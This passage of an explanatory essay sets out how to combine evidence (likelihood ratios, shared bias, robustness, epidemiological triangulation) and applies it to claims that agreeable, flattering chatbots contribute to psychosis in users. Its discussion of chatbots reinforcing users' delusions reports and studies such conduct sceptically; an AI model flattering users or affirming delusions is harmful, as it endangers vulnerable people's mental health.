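Suppose that two evidence streams, A and B, both report harm. The condition is that they are independent given the claim: once we know whether chatbots cause harm, learning what A reports tells us nothing more about what B will report. The probability that both report harm is then a simple product:

P(A and B, if the claim is true) = P(A, if true) × P(B, if true)

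P(A and B, if the claim is false) = P(A, if false) × P(B, if false)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one gives the rule:

likelihood ratio of A and B together = likelihood ratio of A × likelihood ratio of B

Stegenga and Menon (2017) use this derivation in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* to show when agreement strengthens a case. Streams that meet the condition can still tend to agree, because a real harm would show up in all of them. The condition rules out any other reason for them to agree.

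Suppose five streams each report harm with probability 0.8 if harm is real and 0.4 if it is not, so that each report of harm has a likelihood ratio of 2. If all five report harm, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, and a reader who gave the claim a 10% chance should now give it about 78%. One report alone would have raised that only to 18%.

Evidence with ratios closer to 1 adds up much more slowly. Under the previous section's assumptions, the flattery experiments had a ratio of about 1.2 for the triggering claim. Five independent results of that strength would raise a probability of 10% only to 22%, and it would take 13 to reach a combined ratio of 10. Anyone who habitually relies on many weak arguments therefore needs either a great many or ones that are not very weak.

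### Adding a shared bias

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that publicity makes every stream report harm, whether or not harm is real. Otherwise the streams behave as before. If *k* streams all report harm, their combined likelihood ratio is:

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8^k) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4^k)

The table compares the two situations for a reader who starts at 10%.

| Agreeing streams | Ratio without shared bias | Chance the claim is true | Ratio with shared bias | Chance the claim is true |
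|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 2 | 4 | 31% | 2.8 | 24% |
| 3 | 8 | 47% | 3.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 16 | 64% | 3.8 | 30% |
| 5 | 32 | 78% | 3.6 | 29% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99% | 2.0 | 18% |

A small chance of shared bias matters most when many streams agree. If harm is not real, five streams that err independently will all report it only about 1% of the time, while the bias produces the same agreement 10% of the time. Even if harm is real, each stream has a 20% chance of missing it, so full agreement becomes less likely as streams are added. Ten unbiased streams would all detect a real harm only 11% of the time. If all ten report harm, the reader should therefore be 91% sure that the bias is at work, in which case the reports result from publicity and are not evidence of harm.

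Even perfect streams could not raise the ratio above 10, because if the harm is not real, the bias alone still produces unanimous reports at least a tenth of the time (1 ÷ 0.1 = 10). To justify a ratio of 32, the chance of a shared bias like this would have to be about 3% or less. Few people could be that confident that there was no such bias, since the subject reached psychiatrists through the newspapers.

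### When unanimity weakens a case

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out the same effect for several problems outside medicine. In one, archaeologists want to know whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, and think both equally likely. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five positive tests in a row, then falls towards 50% as more positives follow, because a long unbroken run suggests the pot came from one of those workshops.

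Their second example is a police line-up. They took error rates from an experiment in which witnesses identified the real culprit 52% of the time, and assumed that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups are biased, so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

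A dissenting report can therefore strengthen the case for harm. In the publicity example, the bias makes every stream report harm, so a single report of no harm shows that the bias is absent. Four reports of harm out of five give a ratio of 5.3, compared with 3.6 for five out of five. Nine out of ten give 171, compared with 2.0 for ten out of ten. The size of this reversal depends on the extreme assumption that the bias never fails. If each stream affected by publicity still had a 5% chance of reporting no harm, nine out of ten would give a ratio of only 8.3, which is still higher than the 2.6 for ten out of ten. John Torous's report of no wave of patients is a dissent of this sort. It counts against a large effect, but it also suggests that publicity doesn't make every psychiatrist see cases.

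Under ancient Jewish law, a court of 23 judges acquitted any defendant whom all of them had voted to condemn. Gunn and colleagues justify this rule with the same statistical logic, but the passage they quote from the Talmud gives a different reason, that the court must postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

In the blog post *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, a critic found Gunn and colleagues' conclusions mostly reasonable but exaggerated, and could not believe that a large group of agreeing witnesses might do no better than a random guess. That result does need strong assumptions. A line-up must be either fair or badly biased, and witnesses at a biased one must pick innocent and guilty suspects equally often. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that real biases vary in strength, and that the answer depends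 heavily on how they vary. They note that if biased tests are still slightly informative, the probability falls for a while and then climbs towards certainty as results accumulate.

They also consider a bias that is related to the truth. If 80% of the pots from the unusual workshops were British, a long run of positive tests would leave the probability at 80%. Publicity about chatbots may work like this, since journalists have more to write about if the harm is real. If heavy publicity were twice as likely when the harm is real, unanimous reports would still be some evidence of harm, with a likelihood ratio that settles at about 2.

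### Consilience, robustness and false agreement

Philosophers defended convergence arguments long before anyone calculated their limits. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell coined the term *consilience of inductions* for the support a hypothesis gains when different kinds of evidence lead to it. The favourite modern example is the physicist Jean Perrin's case for atoms. Perrin compared 13 ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, and found that they agreed. This agreement would be extremely unlikely if matter were not made of molecules.

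William Wimsatt called such agreement *robustness* and gave a simple argument for it, which Schupbach sets out in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. If each of *n* methods has probability *p* of misleading us, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them mislead us is *p* to the power of *n*, which shrinks with every method added. For the five streams above, that is 0.4 to the power of 5, or about 1%. This is the chance of five false reports if harm is not real. It differs from the chance that the claim is false, which was still 22% in that example because the claim started out improbable. The shared bias raises the chance of five false reports from 1% to 11%.

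Wimsatt also used the word *pseudorobustness* for agreement among methods that are less independent than they look. Stegenga and Menon illustrate it with the mesosome, a structure that biologists reported inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. Philip Fitz-James saw mesosomes with light and electron microscopes and after several chemical treatments, and other researchers spent years trying to find out what mesosomes did. Most biologists now think that preparing the samples created them, and the evidence from both kinds of microscope relied on a shared preparation technique.

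Pseudorobust evidence can also support a true claim. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that the substance which passes traits between certain bacteria is DNA, including its chemical composition, its molecular weight and its response to enzymes. Critics replied that all six tests used the same purified extract, which could have contained up to 5% undetected protein. The critics were right that the tests shared this weakness, but the substance was DNA. The evidence on AI psychosis has a similar shared weakness, because nearly all the case reports, press stories and chat logs began with someone suspecting that a chatbot had harmed a particular person.

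Even methods with no equipment or theory in common can fail the condition for multiplying ratios, because the facts they reveal can be related. In an invented murder case, Stegenga and Menon suppose that half the suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% and 40% of the others, so each clue favors La Jolla by a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the ratios would give 2.25. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the true combined ratio is 0.5. Together the clues lower the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 33%. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived and do not say that such cases are common.

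### One unreliable instrument or two

The *variety-of-evidence thesis* is that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a claim more strongly. Its supporters include John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap, according to *Evidence Amalgamation in the Sciences*. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by Bovens and Hartmann, gives a counterexample in which two positive results from one instrument are stronger evidence than one positive result from each of two independent instruments.

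In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which gives positive results at a fixed rate whatever the truth. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a randomiser gives a positive result 20% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that the instrument tests the hypothesis directly.

If the hypothesis is true, a single instrument gives two positive results either because it is reliable (probability 0.2) or because it is a randomiser that came up positive twice (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032). If the hypothesis is false, only a randomiser can do it. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

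(0.2 + 0.032) ÷ 0.032 = 7.25

With two instruments, each result is a separate piece of evidence. An instrument gives a positive result with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if it is false, so the combined ratio is:

(0.36 ÷ 0.16) × (0.36 ÷ 0.16) ≈ 5.1

The single instrument does better because its second result is also evidence about whether the instrument is reliable. A randomiser seldom gives two positives, so getting two suggests that the instrument works. If the hypothesis starts at 50%, two positives raise the probability that the single instrument is reliable from 20% to 76%. With two separate instruments, that probability rises to only 46% for each. Once an instrument has at least an even chance of being reliable, two instruments always do better than one.

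Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the randomiser because unreliable sources are often biased in one direction and then err the same way every time. With the numbers above, suppose that a fifth of unreliable instruments always give positive results and the rest never do. A second positive result from the same instrument then adds nothing, so the ratio stays at 2.25, while positive results from two instruments still give 5.1. This model fits the evidence on chatbots better than the randomiser does. A clinician who is convinced that chatbots cause psychosis will probably blame them in the next case too, so a second clinician's judgement is worth more than a second case from the same clinician.

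The thesis still has exceptions after the randomiser is replaced. Claveau found some when sources share only some of their errors, but only if each source was at least 82% likely to be unreliable. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier separated variety in who reports from variety in what they test, and found exceptions with much better sources. In one of their examples, a source is 75% likely to be reliable and tests two predictions of a hypothesis. Each prediction has a 33% chance of coming true if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. A positive report on one prediction raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A positive report from the same source on the other prediction then *lowers* it to 67%. Even if the hypothesis is true, both predictions come true only 11% of the time, so a source that confirms both starts to look biased. A psychiatrist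 who found one rare sign after another in the same patient might arouse the same suspicion.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is a rule of thumb with many exceptions. In about 28% of the combinations of settings they examined, slightly more variety in the predictions tested did not strengthen the case. They warn against reading such percentages as probabilities, because nobody knows which settings are common in real research. In their model, however, replacing sources that share all their errors with sources that share none always made positive reports stronger evidence.

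Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, make the two kinds of source less extreme. Their reliable study makes random errors, and their biased one, which a drug company might sponsor, finds benefits too often but not always. They show an exception to the thesis, in which repeating the same kind of study beats varying it if a biased study would have a higher likelihood ratio than an ordinary one. This exception rarely matters. An ordinary study with a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect has a ratio of 16. (Osimani and Landes swap the two error rates and get 95 to 20, or 4.75.) A sponsored study that always detected a real effect could beat 16 only if its false positive rate were below 6.25%, barely above the ordinary 5%. A bias that produces reports of harm whether or not harm occurred has a ratio of 1, so varied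 evidence protects better against it in their model too.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach thinks that independence is the wrong way to describe useful variety in evidence, and takes Brownian motion as the main example. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water. He saw the same motion with other pollens and then with powdered minerals. These experiments were very similar and could have shared many errors, so they were far from independent. Yet each ruled out a rival explanation. The other pollens showed that the first pollen's peculiar shape wasn't the cause, and the minerals showed that a life force wasn't. Perrin later cited such results as evidence that invisible movements in the liquid cause the motion.

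On this account, when the favoured explanation and a rival both fit the evidence so far, a new result adds support if the favoured explanation predicts it and the rival predicts that it won't occur. Schupbach proves that such a result raises the probability of the favoured explanation. How much it rises depends partly on how plausible the rival was. Ruling out one rival doesn't rule out others that nobody has thought of.

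Checking for a shared error can be more useful than finding another source. In the shared-bias example, the reader gives the claim a 29% probability after five agreeing streams. A sixth that is open to the same publicity would lower this to 26%, while a sixth of the same quality that publicity could not affect would raise it to 45%. Proof that publicity had played no part in the first five would raise it to 78%.

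For AI psychosis, one major rival explanation is that people who are already becoming ill turn to chatbots. We would expect to see the press stories, support-group counts and most of the chat logs if that were true too, so collecting more of them does little to rule it out. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues used random assignment, which rules out this kind of explanation, but only for people's feeling that they were in the right about a quarrel. Dated chat logs and clinical notes would test it for psychosis itself.

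In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts that Schupbach's account suits some experiments but denies that it covers many cases of agreement among models. Moving molecules would explain why mineral particles jitter in water, but a real harm would explain why two computer models both predict it only if the models are also reliable. Harris argues that if the models make incompatible assumptions about the same system, we cannot use Schupbach's account to show that their agreement supports the prediction. This problem applies to the models of delusional spirals, which make different assumptions about how a chatbot chooses its replies.

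### Stegenga's objections

In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), Stegenga argues that convergence is of little practical use to scientists, partly because independence is hard to define and harder to confirm. For example, researchers often calibrate a new technique against an old one, so the two may agree for that reason alone. In later work, Stegenga and Menon largely solve the problem of definition. They argue that what matters is independence given the claim, and that shared assumptions are harmless if they are well established. Two microscopes may both rely on the theory of light without weakening the case. But Stegenga and Menon concede that researchers can seldom tell whether the condition holds. Epidemiologists can partly address this through triangulation. Under criteria proposed by Debbie Lawlor and colleagues, they name the main bias of each approach in advance.

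Stegenga's central objection is that different methods usually disagree, and that robustness is then "worse than useless". His example is how influenza spreads. Clinicians cited years of outbreaks that stayed local, which suggested spread by close contact. Virologists cited an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane, experiments in which prisoners breathed the virus through filters, and mathematical models, all of which suggested spread through the air. In 2007 the UK health department wrote that the "balance of evidence" favoured droplets and contact, but it did not explain how it had weighed the evidence.

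The multiplication rule still works when streams disagree. In the five-stream example, a stream that finds no harm has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third. If three streams report harm and two do not, the combined ratio is 8 ÷ 9, and the reader's probability of harm ends up at 9%, almost where it began. In *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, Hey (2015) replies to Stegenga with cases from clinical research. Hey treats robustness as an aim of inquiry, so disagreement gives researchers a reason to keep working. Some disagreements also disappear on inspection. Østergaard and Torous, for example, turned out to be talking about different patients.

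A harder problem, which Stegenga calls *incongruity*, is that results may not be about the same thing. Researchers have found an odds ratio of 26 for poor replies to psychotic statements, a shift of 1.04 points in how right people felt, and 38 psychiatric patients whom chatbots had potentially harmed. None of these results measures how often chatbots cause psychosis. Turning them into likelihood ratios for a claim about that frequency requires further assumptions, and a mistaken assumption used for several streams introduces a shared bias.

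Stegenga also argues that no neutral rule exists for combining different kinds of evidence. A later version of the argument borrows from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many voters' rankings into one. The field's best-known theorem shows that no method of doing this can meet a few reasonable-looking conditions. Lehtinen rejects the conditions that Stegenga carries over from voting. One of them implies that evidence can rank hypotheses but can't show how strongly it favours one over another. Lehtinen replies that anyone who treats a piece of evidence as relevant already knows something about how it compares with the rest.

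This reply shows that weak evidence can be combined, but it doesn't supply a neutral rule for combining it. *Statistics as a social activity* (Gelman and O'Rourke, 2024) describes several methods in use, from averaging and weighted statistical models to peer review and meta-analysis. Bayes' rule is neutral only once people have agreed on the probabilities to put into it. Two readers might both start by giving a claim a 10% probability, see the same five unanimous streams, and disagree only about the chance of a shared bias. The reader who puts that chance at 5% will end up giving the claim a 40% probability, while the reader who puts it at 20% will end up giving the claim a 20% probability.

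## Triangulation in epidemiology

In epidemiology, *triangulation* means testing one causal claim by comparing approaches whose main biases are different and unrelated. This helps when two readers disagree about the chance of a shared bias, because they can't settle that disagreement by collecting more evidence open to the same bias.

The idea is older than the use of the term "triangulation" in epidemiology. In 1965 *The Environment and Disease*, by the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, described nine "viewpoints" from which to judge whether an association is causal. Five concern how strong the association is, whether different researchers have found it in different circumstances, whether it is specific to one disease, whether the exposure came first and whether the risk rises with the dose. The other four are biological plausibility, coherence with what is known about the disease,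 experimental evidence and analogy with known causes. Many people call these the Bradford Hill criteria, but Hill said none was indispensable.

Hill also warned that studies can agree because they share a mistake. Suppose researchers ask patients having ulcer surgery about recent crises at home, and compare them with patients having hernia surgery. A man whose wife has just left him still needs an urgent operation for a perforated ulcer, but he may put off a hernia operation. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises don't cause ulcers, and repeating the study won't reveal the error. Hill put more weight on similar results "reached in quite different ways".

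### The five criteria

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, turned this advice into five minimum criteria:

1. Researchers compare at least two approaches, and ideally more, whose main sources of bias are different and unrelated.
2. All the approaches address the same causal question.
3. The comparison takes account of when people were exposed and for how long.
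4. Researchers state the main biases of each approach.
5. Where possible, they also state which way each bias should push the result. Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions.

The fifth criterion makes agreement between approaches much more informative. If one approach tends to exaggerate a harm and another tends to understate it, but both find it, their known biases are unlikely to explain the agreement.

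Running several statistical methods on one dataset does not count as triangulation. Suppose a survey records how much people use chatbots but not how well they slept beforehand. Poor sleep might be a *confounder*, something that affects both the exposure (here, chatbot use) and the outcome. Three ways of adjusting for age, income and drug use may give nearly the same answer, but none of them can adjust for sleep. Lawlor and colleagues say that the shared answer is then likely to be confounded.

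One of their examples is whether breastfeeding makes children slimmer. Cohort studies found that breastfed children later had a lower body mass index (BMI). In rich countries, however, better-off mothers are more likely to breastfeed, and most of the studies did not adjust for this, so they probably exaggerated any benefit. Lawlor and colleagues compared the cohorts with four other approaches:

- In five low- and middle-income countries, where better-off mothers were no more likely to breastfeed or were less likely to, breastfeeding was not associated with lower BMI.
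- A trial in Belarus randomly assigned 17,046 mothers to a programme promoting breastfeeding or to usual care. Far more mothers in the programme breastfed, but their children's BMI was no lower at six or eleven. If the programme had also encouraged healthier habits in general, that would have made breastfeeding look better, so this bias can't explain the result.
- For a *negative control*, the researchers chose outcomes that breastfeeding could not plausibly affect: mice and pigeons getting into the home. Breastfeeding was associated with fewer pigeons about as strongly as with less obesity, which suggests that family circumstances explain both.
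- Comparisons between siblings were too imprecise to help.

Except for the sibling comparison, the approaches pointed to no meaningful effect. The cohort studies covered up to 355,301 people, but their size did not remove the confounding.

### When the approaches disagree

In *Evidence triangulation in health research*, Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025) start from the weaknesses of the existing studies and look for new evidence that does not share them. Before comparing results, researchers check that the studies measure the same effect, define the exposure and outcome in compatible ways and cover similar populations. If so, researchers may be able to combine the numerical results, and if not, they can still compare the direction of the results. When one study probably overstates an effect and another probably understates it, the true effect probably lies between the two estimates.

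The main example is whether light drinking protects against dementia. Cohort studies of 73,330 people found the lowest risk among those who drank no more than about 12.5 grams of alcohol a day. Differences in income and health could exaggerate any protective effect. Twin studies avoid much of this problem, but few pairs include one twin who drinks and one who doesn't. A Swedish twin study found no significant difference between light drinkers and abstainers, while a Finnish one found the lowest risk in light drinkers. *Mendelian randomisation* uses genetic variants that influence drinking and are inherited largely by chance. One such study linked more drinking to a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease, and another linked it to earlier onset. The studies least exposed to confounding by lifestyle therefore give little support to a protective effect.

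Gutierrez and colleagues warn that triangulation may not increase confidence if all the biases run in the same direction. Wolters (2025), in *Triangulation in biomedical research*, adds that different methods can share an error that comes from their data. If a hospital misses many cases of dementia, every analysis of its records will miss them too.

### Smoking and lung cancer

By 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisory committee had 29 studies that asked people about their past smoking and seven that followed smokers and non-smokers over time. The two designs are open to different errors. A man with lung cancer may overstate how much he used to smoke because of his diagnosis, which can't affect the answers of a man who joins a study while healthy.

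In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, the statistician Ronald Fisher accepted that there had been a good case for further investigation, but objected that later work had largely repeated the same kind of observation. Those observations did not rule out an unknown trait that led people both to smoke and to develop cancer.

*Smoking and lung cancer* (Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, 2009), a reprint of a 1959 review, answered this objection with a calculation. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a trait X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *r*. If a share *p*₁ of smokers and a share *p*₀ of non-smokers have X, the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk is:

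(1 + *p*₁(*r* − 1)) ÷ (1 + *p*₀(*r* − 1))

This ratio can't exceed either *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀ or *r*. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. X would therefore have to be at least nine times as common among smokers and raise the risk at least ninefold. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need to have it. For heavy smokers, whose risk was about 60 times that of non-smokers, both minimums rise to 60. Nobody could suggest a plausible candidate for X.

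Cornfield and colleagues also tested a prediction of a rival explanation. Joseph Berkson had argued that the studies that followed people over time had selected unusually healthy non-smokers. If so, the difference in death rates between smokers and non-smokers should have shrunk as the studies went on, but it grew.

Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, found that the 1964 and 1982 committees gave most weight to the strength of the association and its coherence, including whether risk rose with dose, and less to consistency between studies.

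### Vitamin E, hormones and heart disease

In 1993, two studies in the same issue of a leading medical journal found substantially less heart disease among people who took vitamin E. By about 2000, more than a third of US adults took supplements containing it (Davey Smith, *Post–Modern Epidemiology*, 2019). Successive trials then found no benefit. One of them followed nearly 15,000 male doctors for an average of eight years (NutraIngredients-USA, *Vitamins E and C not OK for CVD*, 2008).

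Researchers often explain such conflicts by saying that the trials tested something different. Davey Smith points out that this explanation doesn't work for vitamin E, because the trials tested the same supplements and the earlier studies had found an apparent benefit within a few years. People who choose to take vitamins probably differ from people who don't in diet, exercise and wealth, so another observational study of vitamin users would have had the same problem.

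The evidence on hormone therapy for menopause followed a similar course at first. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that a 1998 analysis pooled the observational studies and found that women taking oestrogen alone had 0.70 times the usual risk of coronary heart disease, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.75. For oestrogen combined with progestin, the figure was 0.66. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of more than 16,000 women, found that the combined treatment raised the risk to 1.29 times that of women taking a placebo. The narrow interval in the 1998 analysis showed only that chance was unlikely to explain the lower risk.

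Cornfield's formula helps explain why confounding was a much greater danger here than for smoking. A relative risk of 0.70 among users means non-users have 1.43 times the risk of users. A harmful lifestyle that tripled the risk would produce this ratio if 60% of non-users and 27% of users had it. Several smaller differences could together produce the same ratio.

The hormone case is less clear-cut than vitamin E because the trials and the observational studies differed in when women started treatment. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that most women in the trial started long after menopause, and that later analyses suggested a different risk for younger women. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began removing heart-disease statements from the drugs' most prominent warnings. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based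 menopause drugs* (2025) reports that officials cited studies suggesting few risks when women start before 60 and within ten years of the onset of symptoms. It also reports that some doctors thought the decision process was flawed. *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk* (Swain, 2026) describes a long-term study that found no increased risk of heart attack or stroke at ages 45 to 59. That result weakens the case for a general warning, but it doesn't support the earlier claim that hormones prevent almost a third of heart disease.

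### Social media and adolescent mental health

In the *World Happiness Report 2026*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the researcher Zach Rausch argue that social media harms adolescents on a scale large enough to affect whole populations. They draw on teenagers' own accounts, the observations of parents and teachers, companies' internal documents, surveys, studies that follow children over time, experiments and natural experiments. In a natural experiment, researchers compare similar people whose exposure differs because of a change the researchers did not arrange, such as a new law.

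Critics doubt that these lines of evidence are independent. Teenagers, parents and teachers have all heard that social media is harmful, and most surveys ask the same teenagers to report both their use and their mood. The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that much of the evidence is correlational and that teenagers who are already struggling may use social media more.

Studies that follow children over time can test whether social media use or mental health symptoms came first, but recent ones conflict. In 2025 Jason Nagata's team reported that, among nearly 12,000 American children, depressive symptoms tended to rise after social media use did, and not the other way round. A University of Manchester study of 25,000 pupils, published around the turn of 2026, found no evidence that heavier use led to later symptoms of anxiety or depression.

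Experiments avoid the problem that people choose whether to use social media. In a 2025 paper, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues reported that people who left Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 US election felt 0.06 standard deviations better than people who left for only one week. For Instagram the difference was 0.04. But participants knew which group they were in and may have expected to feel better. They were also adults who left while most of their friends stayed. The benefit could be larger if a whole school gave up social media together, so the experiment doesn't test Haidt and Rausch's claim directly.

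The best evidence of a different kind comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one US college after another. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Students could not choose when Facebook reached their college, and few had heard that it might harm them. However, the study covers young adults using Facebook on computers between 2004 and 2006.

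Haidt and Rausch ask separately whether social media is safe for children and whether it caused the rise in adolescent mental illness. Their evidence is stronger on the first question. The share of US adolescents reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8% in 2010 to about 20% in 2021. If proneness to depression follows a bell curve, that is a shift of about 0.56 standard deviations, more than six times the effect of Facebook's arrival. Heavier use by younger people might have larger effects, but the experiments don't show it. Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, which began in December 2025, should be a better test because it applies to whole groups of friends.

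### Applying the criteria to AI psychosis

The table lists the main evidence streams on AI psychosis. The last column shows whether each stream's main bias would make chatbots look more or less harmful than they are.

| Evidence stream | Question answered | Main bias | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reports | Could a chatbot have contributed to this patient's illness? | Clinicians write up cases in which they already suspect a chatbot | More harmful |
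| Press stories and support-group counts | Which episodes do people blame on chatbots? | Publicity prompts reports | More harmful |
| Patient records | How many patients have notes that suggest harm? | Staff seldom ask about chatbots, but raters infer harm from brief notes | Mixed |
| Chat logs of people with delusions | How do chatbots behave in these conversations? | No comparison with users who stayed well | More harmful |
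| Formal models | Could agreement alone produce false certainty? | Simulated users can't leave, but they reason perfectly | Unclear |
| Flattery experiments | Does agreement make people surer that they were right in a quarrel? | Brief exposure and a mild outcome | Unclear |
| Month-long ChatGPT trial | Do people who chat longer become lonelier? | Lonely people may choose to chat longer | More harmful |
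| Company estimates | How many users or conversations show warning signs? | False positives, and users who are ill for other reasons | More harmful |
| Alexander's reader survey | How many acquaintances seem to have AI psychosis? | Friends mislabel some cases and miss others | Mixed |
| Torous's clinic | Are many more people becoming psychotic? | A small increase is invisible, and patients may not mention chatbots | Less harmful |

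These streams don't meet the second criterion, because they address ten different questions and none measures how much heavy chatbot use raises the risk of psychosis. Exposure also ranges from eight rounds of conversation in the flattery experiment to 16 hours a day for Eugene Torres. Where the bias has a clear direction, it makes chatbots look more harmful in five streams and less harmful in one. Agreement among these streams is therefore a reason to investigate, but it falls well short of triangulation.

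### Similar percentages that measure different things

Three of the published frequencies are almost identical, which could easily look like confirmation. In the Danish review, the frequency was 38 patients out of about 54,000, or 0.07%. OpenAI's weekly estimate is also 0.07%, and Anthropic's figure is 0.076%.

| Source | Frequency | What was counted | Out of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish records | 0.07% | Patients with potential harm of any kind | Psychiatric patients | 33 months |
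| OpenAI | 0.07% | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users | One week |
| Anthropic | 0.076% | Conversations that could distort beliefs | Claude conversations | One week |
| Vanderbilt records | 0.013% | Patients with AI psychosis | Mental health patients | 40 months |
| Alexander's survey | 0.012% | Acquaintances with apparent AI psychosis | Estimated contacts | Not fixed |

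The Danish and OpenAI figures no longer match when both are limited to similar problems. Delusions were the main problem for only 11 of the 38 Danish patients, or 0.02% of all patients in the Danish data. The periods also differ, because OpenAI's 0.07% is a weekly figure. If the same ChatGPT users showed signs every week, the yearly figure would still be about 0.07%, but if different users did so each week, it would be 52 × 0.07%, or about 3.6%. We would also expect far more psychosis among psychiatric patients than among ordinary users, so similar rates in the two groups would be surprising if both figures measured psychosis equally well.

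The two lower figures are no more comparable, because one covers mental health patients and the other covers respondents' acquaintances. None of the five figures can confirm another, and their average would have no clear meaning.

### Designs with opposed biases

A cohort study comparing heavy and light chatbot users would probably exaggerate the harm, because people who are becoming ill may use chatbots more. Researchers therefore need other designs that avoid this bias or are biased in the opposite direction.

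**Staggered model releases** could be studied in the same way as Facebook's spread through the colleges. If a company released a more agreeable model in some countries months before others, researchers could compare changes in first episodes of psychosis. A person's illness couldn't affect the release date. But many residents would never use the new model, so comparing whole countries would dilute any harm to users, and the study would need a large number of cases. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023. At the usual rate, roughly 1,000 Italian adults would have had a first episode in that time, and chance could easily hide a change of 6%. Very few Italians were heavy users then, so even a serious risk to them would not have shown up.

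**Negative controls** can reveal whether something other than the chatbot explains an association. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* gives the example of smoking in pregnancy. Fathers' smoking had very little relation to the pregnancy outcomes associated with mothers' smoking, which suggests that the family's way of life did not explain the association. For chatbots, the control could be late-night gaming. If gamers had as much psychosis as equally heavy chatbot users, lost sleep or isolation would be a better explanation than flattery. But gaming might itself contribute to psychosis through lost sleep, and the comparison would then understate the total harm from chatbots. Another control is psychiatric treatment before a person first used a chatbot. If people who later became heavy users had already received more treatment than others, the groups differed before either used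 chatbots.

**Sibling comparisons** would compare heavy chatbot users with brothers or sisters who rarely use chatbots. This removes the effects of a shared upbringing and some of the inherited risk. Lawlor and colleagues warn that errors in measuring exposure distort results more in sibling studies. If siblings misremember their use, a real effect would usually look smaller. Anything that affects only one sibling, such as a breakup or the first signs of illness, also distorts the result more than it would in an ordinary study. Researchers would need dated records of use to see whether heavy use came before or after such events.

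Researchers can combine such designs in one project. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (Treur, Lukas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of whether antidepressants in pregnancy cause attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder in children. The study compared mothers' use with fathers' use, compared siblings whose exposure differed, and compared women who took the drugs during pregnancy with women who had stopped before it. A chatbot study could likewise compare heavy users with people who had given up heavy use.

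Treur and colleagues advise researchers to write down the results they expect from each design before they begin. If chatbots trigger psychosis, heavy users should have a higher risk than their siblings and than equally heavy gamers, and first episodes should rise after an agreeable model is released. If instead people who are already becoming ill turn to chatbots, heavy users may still have a higher risk than their siblings, but first episodes should not rise after the release. Without written predictions, a team could run ten comparisons and publish only the three that fit. Wolters suggests having independent investigators work on different parts of a project, which would be especially useful here because Østergaard's group both issued the first prominent warning and rated the Danish records.

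## Weight of evidence in toxicology

Toxicologists often have to judge a chemical before anyone has run several good studies of exposed people. The evidence may be tumours in rats, damaged cells in a dish and one survey of factory workers. These address different questions, as do the evidence streams on AI psychosis. *Weight of evidence* is the name for the procedures toxicologists and regulators use to grade such evidence and combine it into a verdict. The best-known procedure is that of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization.

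### How the cancer agency combines grades

IARC's *Preamble* (2019), which sets out the agency's rules, defines a *hazard* as something capable of causing cancer and a *risk* as the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. IARC identifies hazards, so it judges general causation and doesn't estimate how many people will fall ill.

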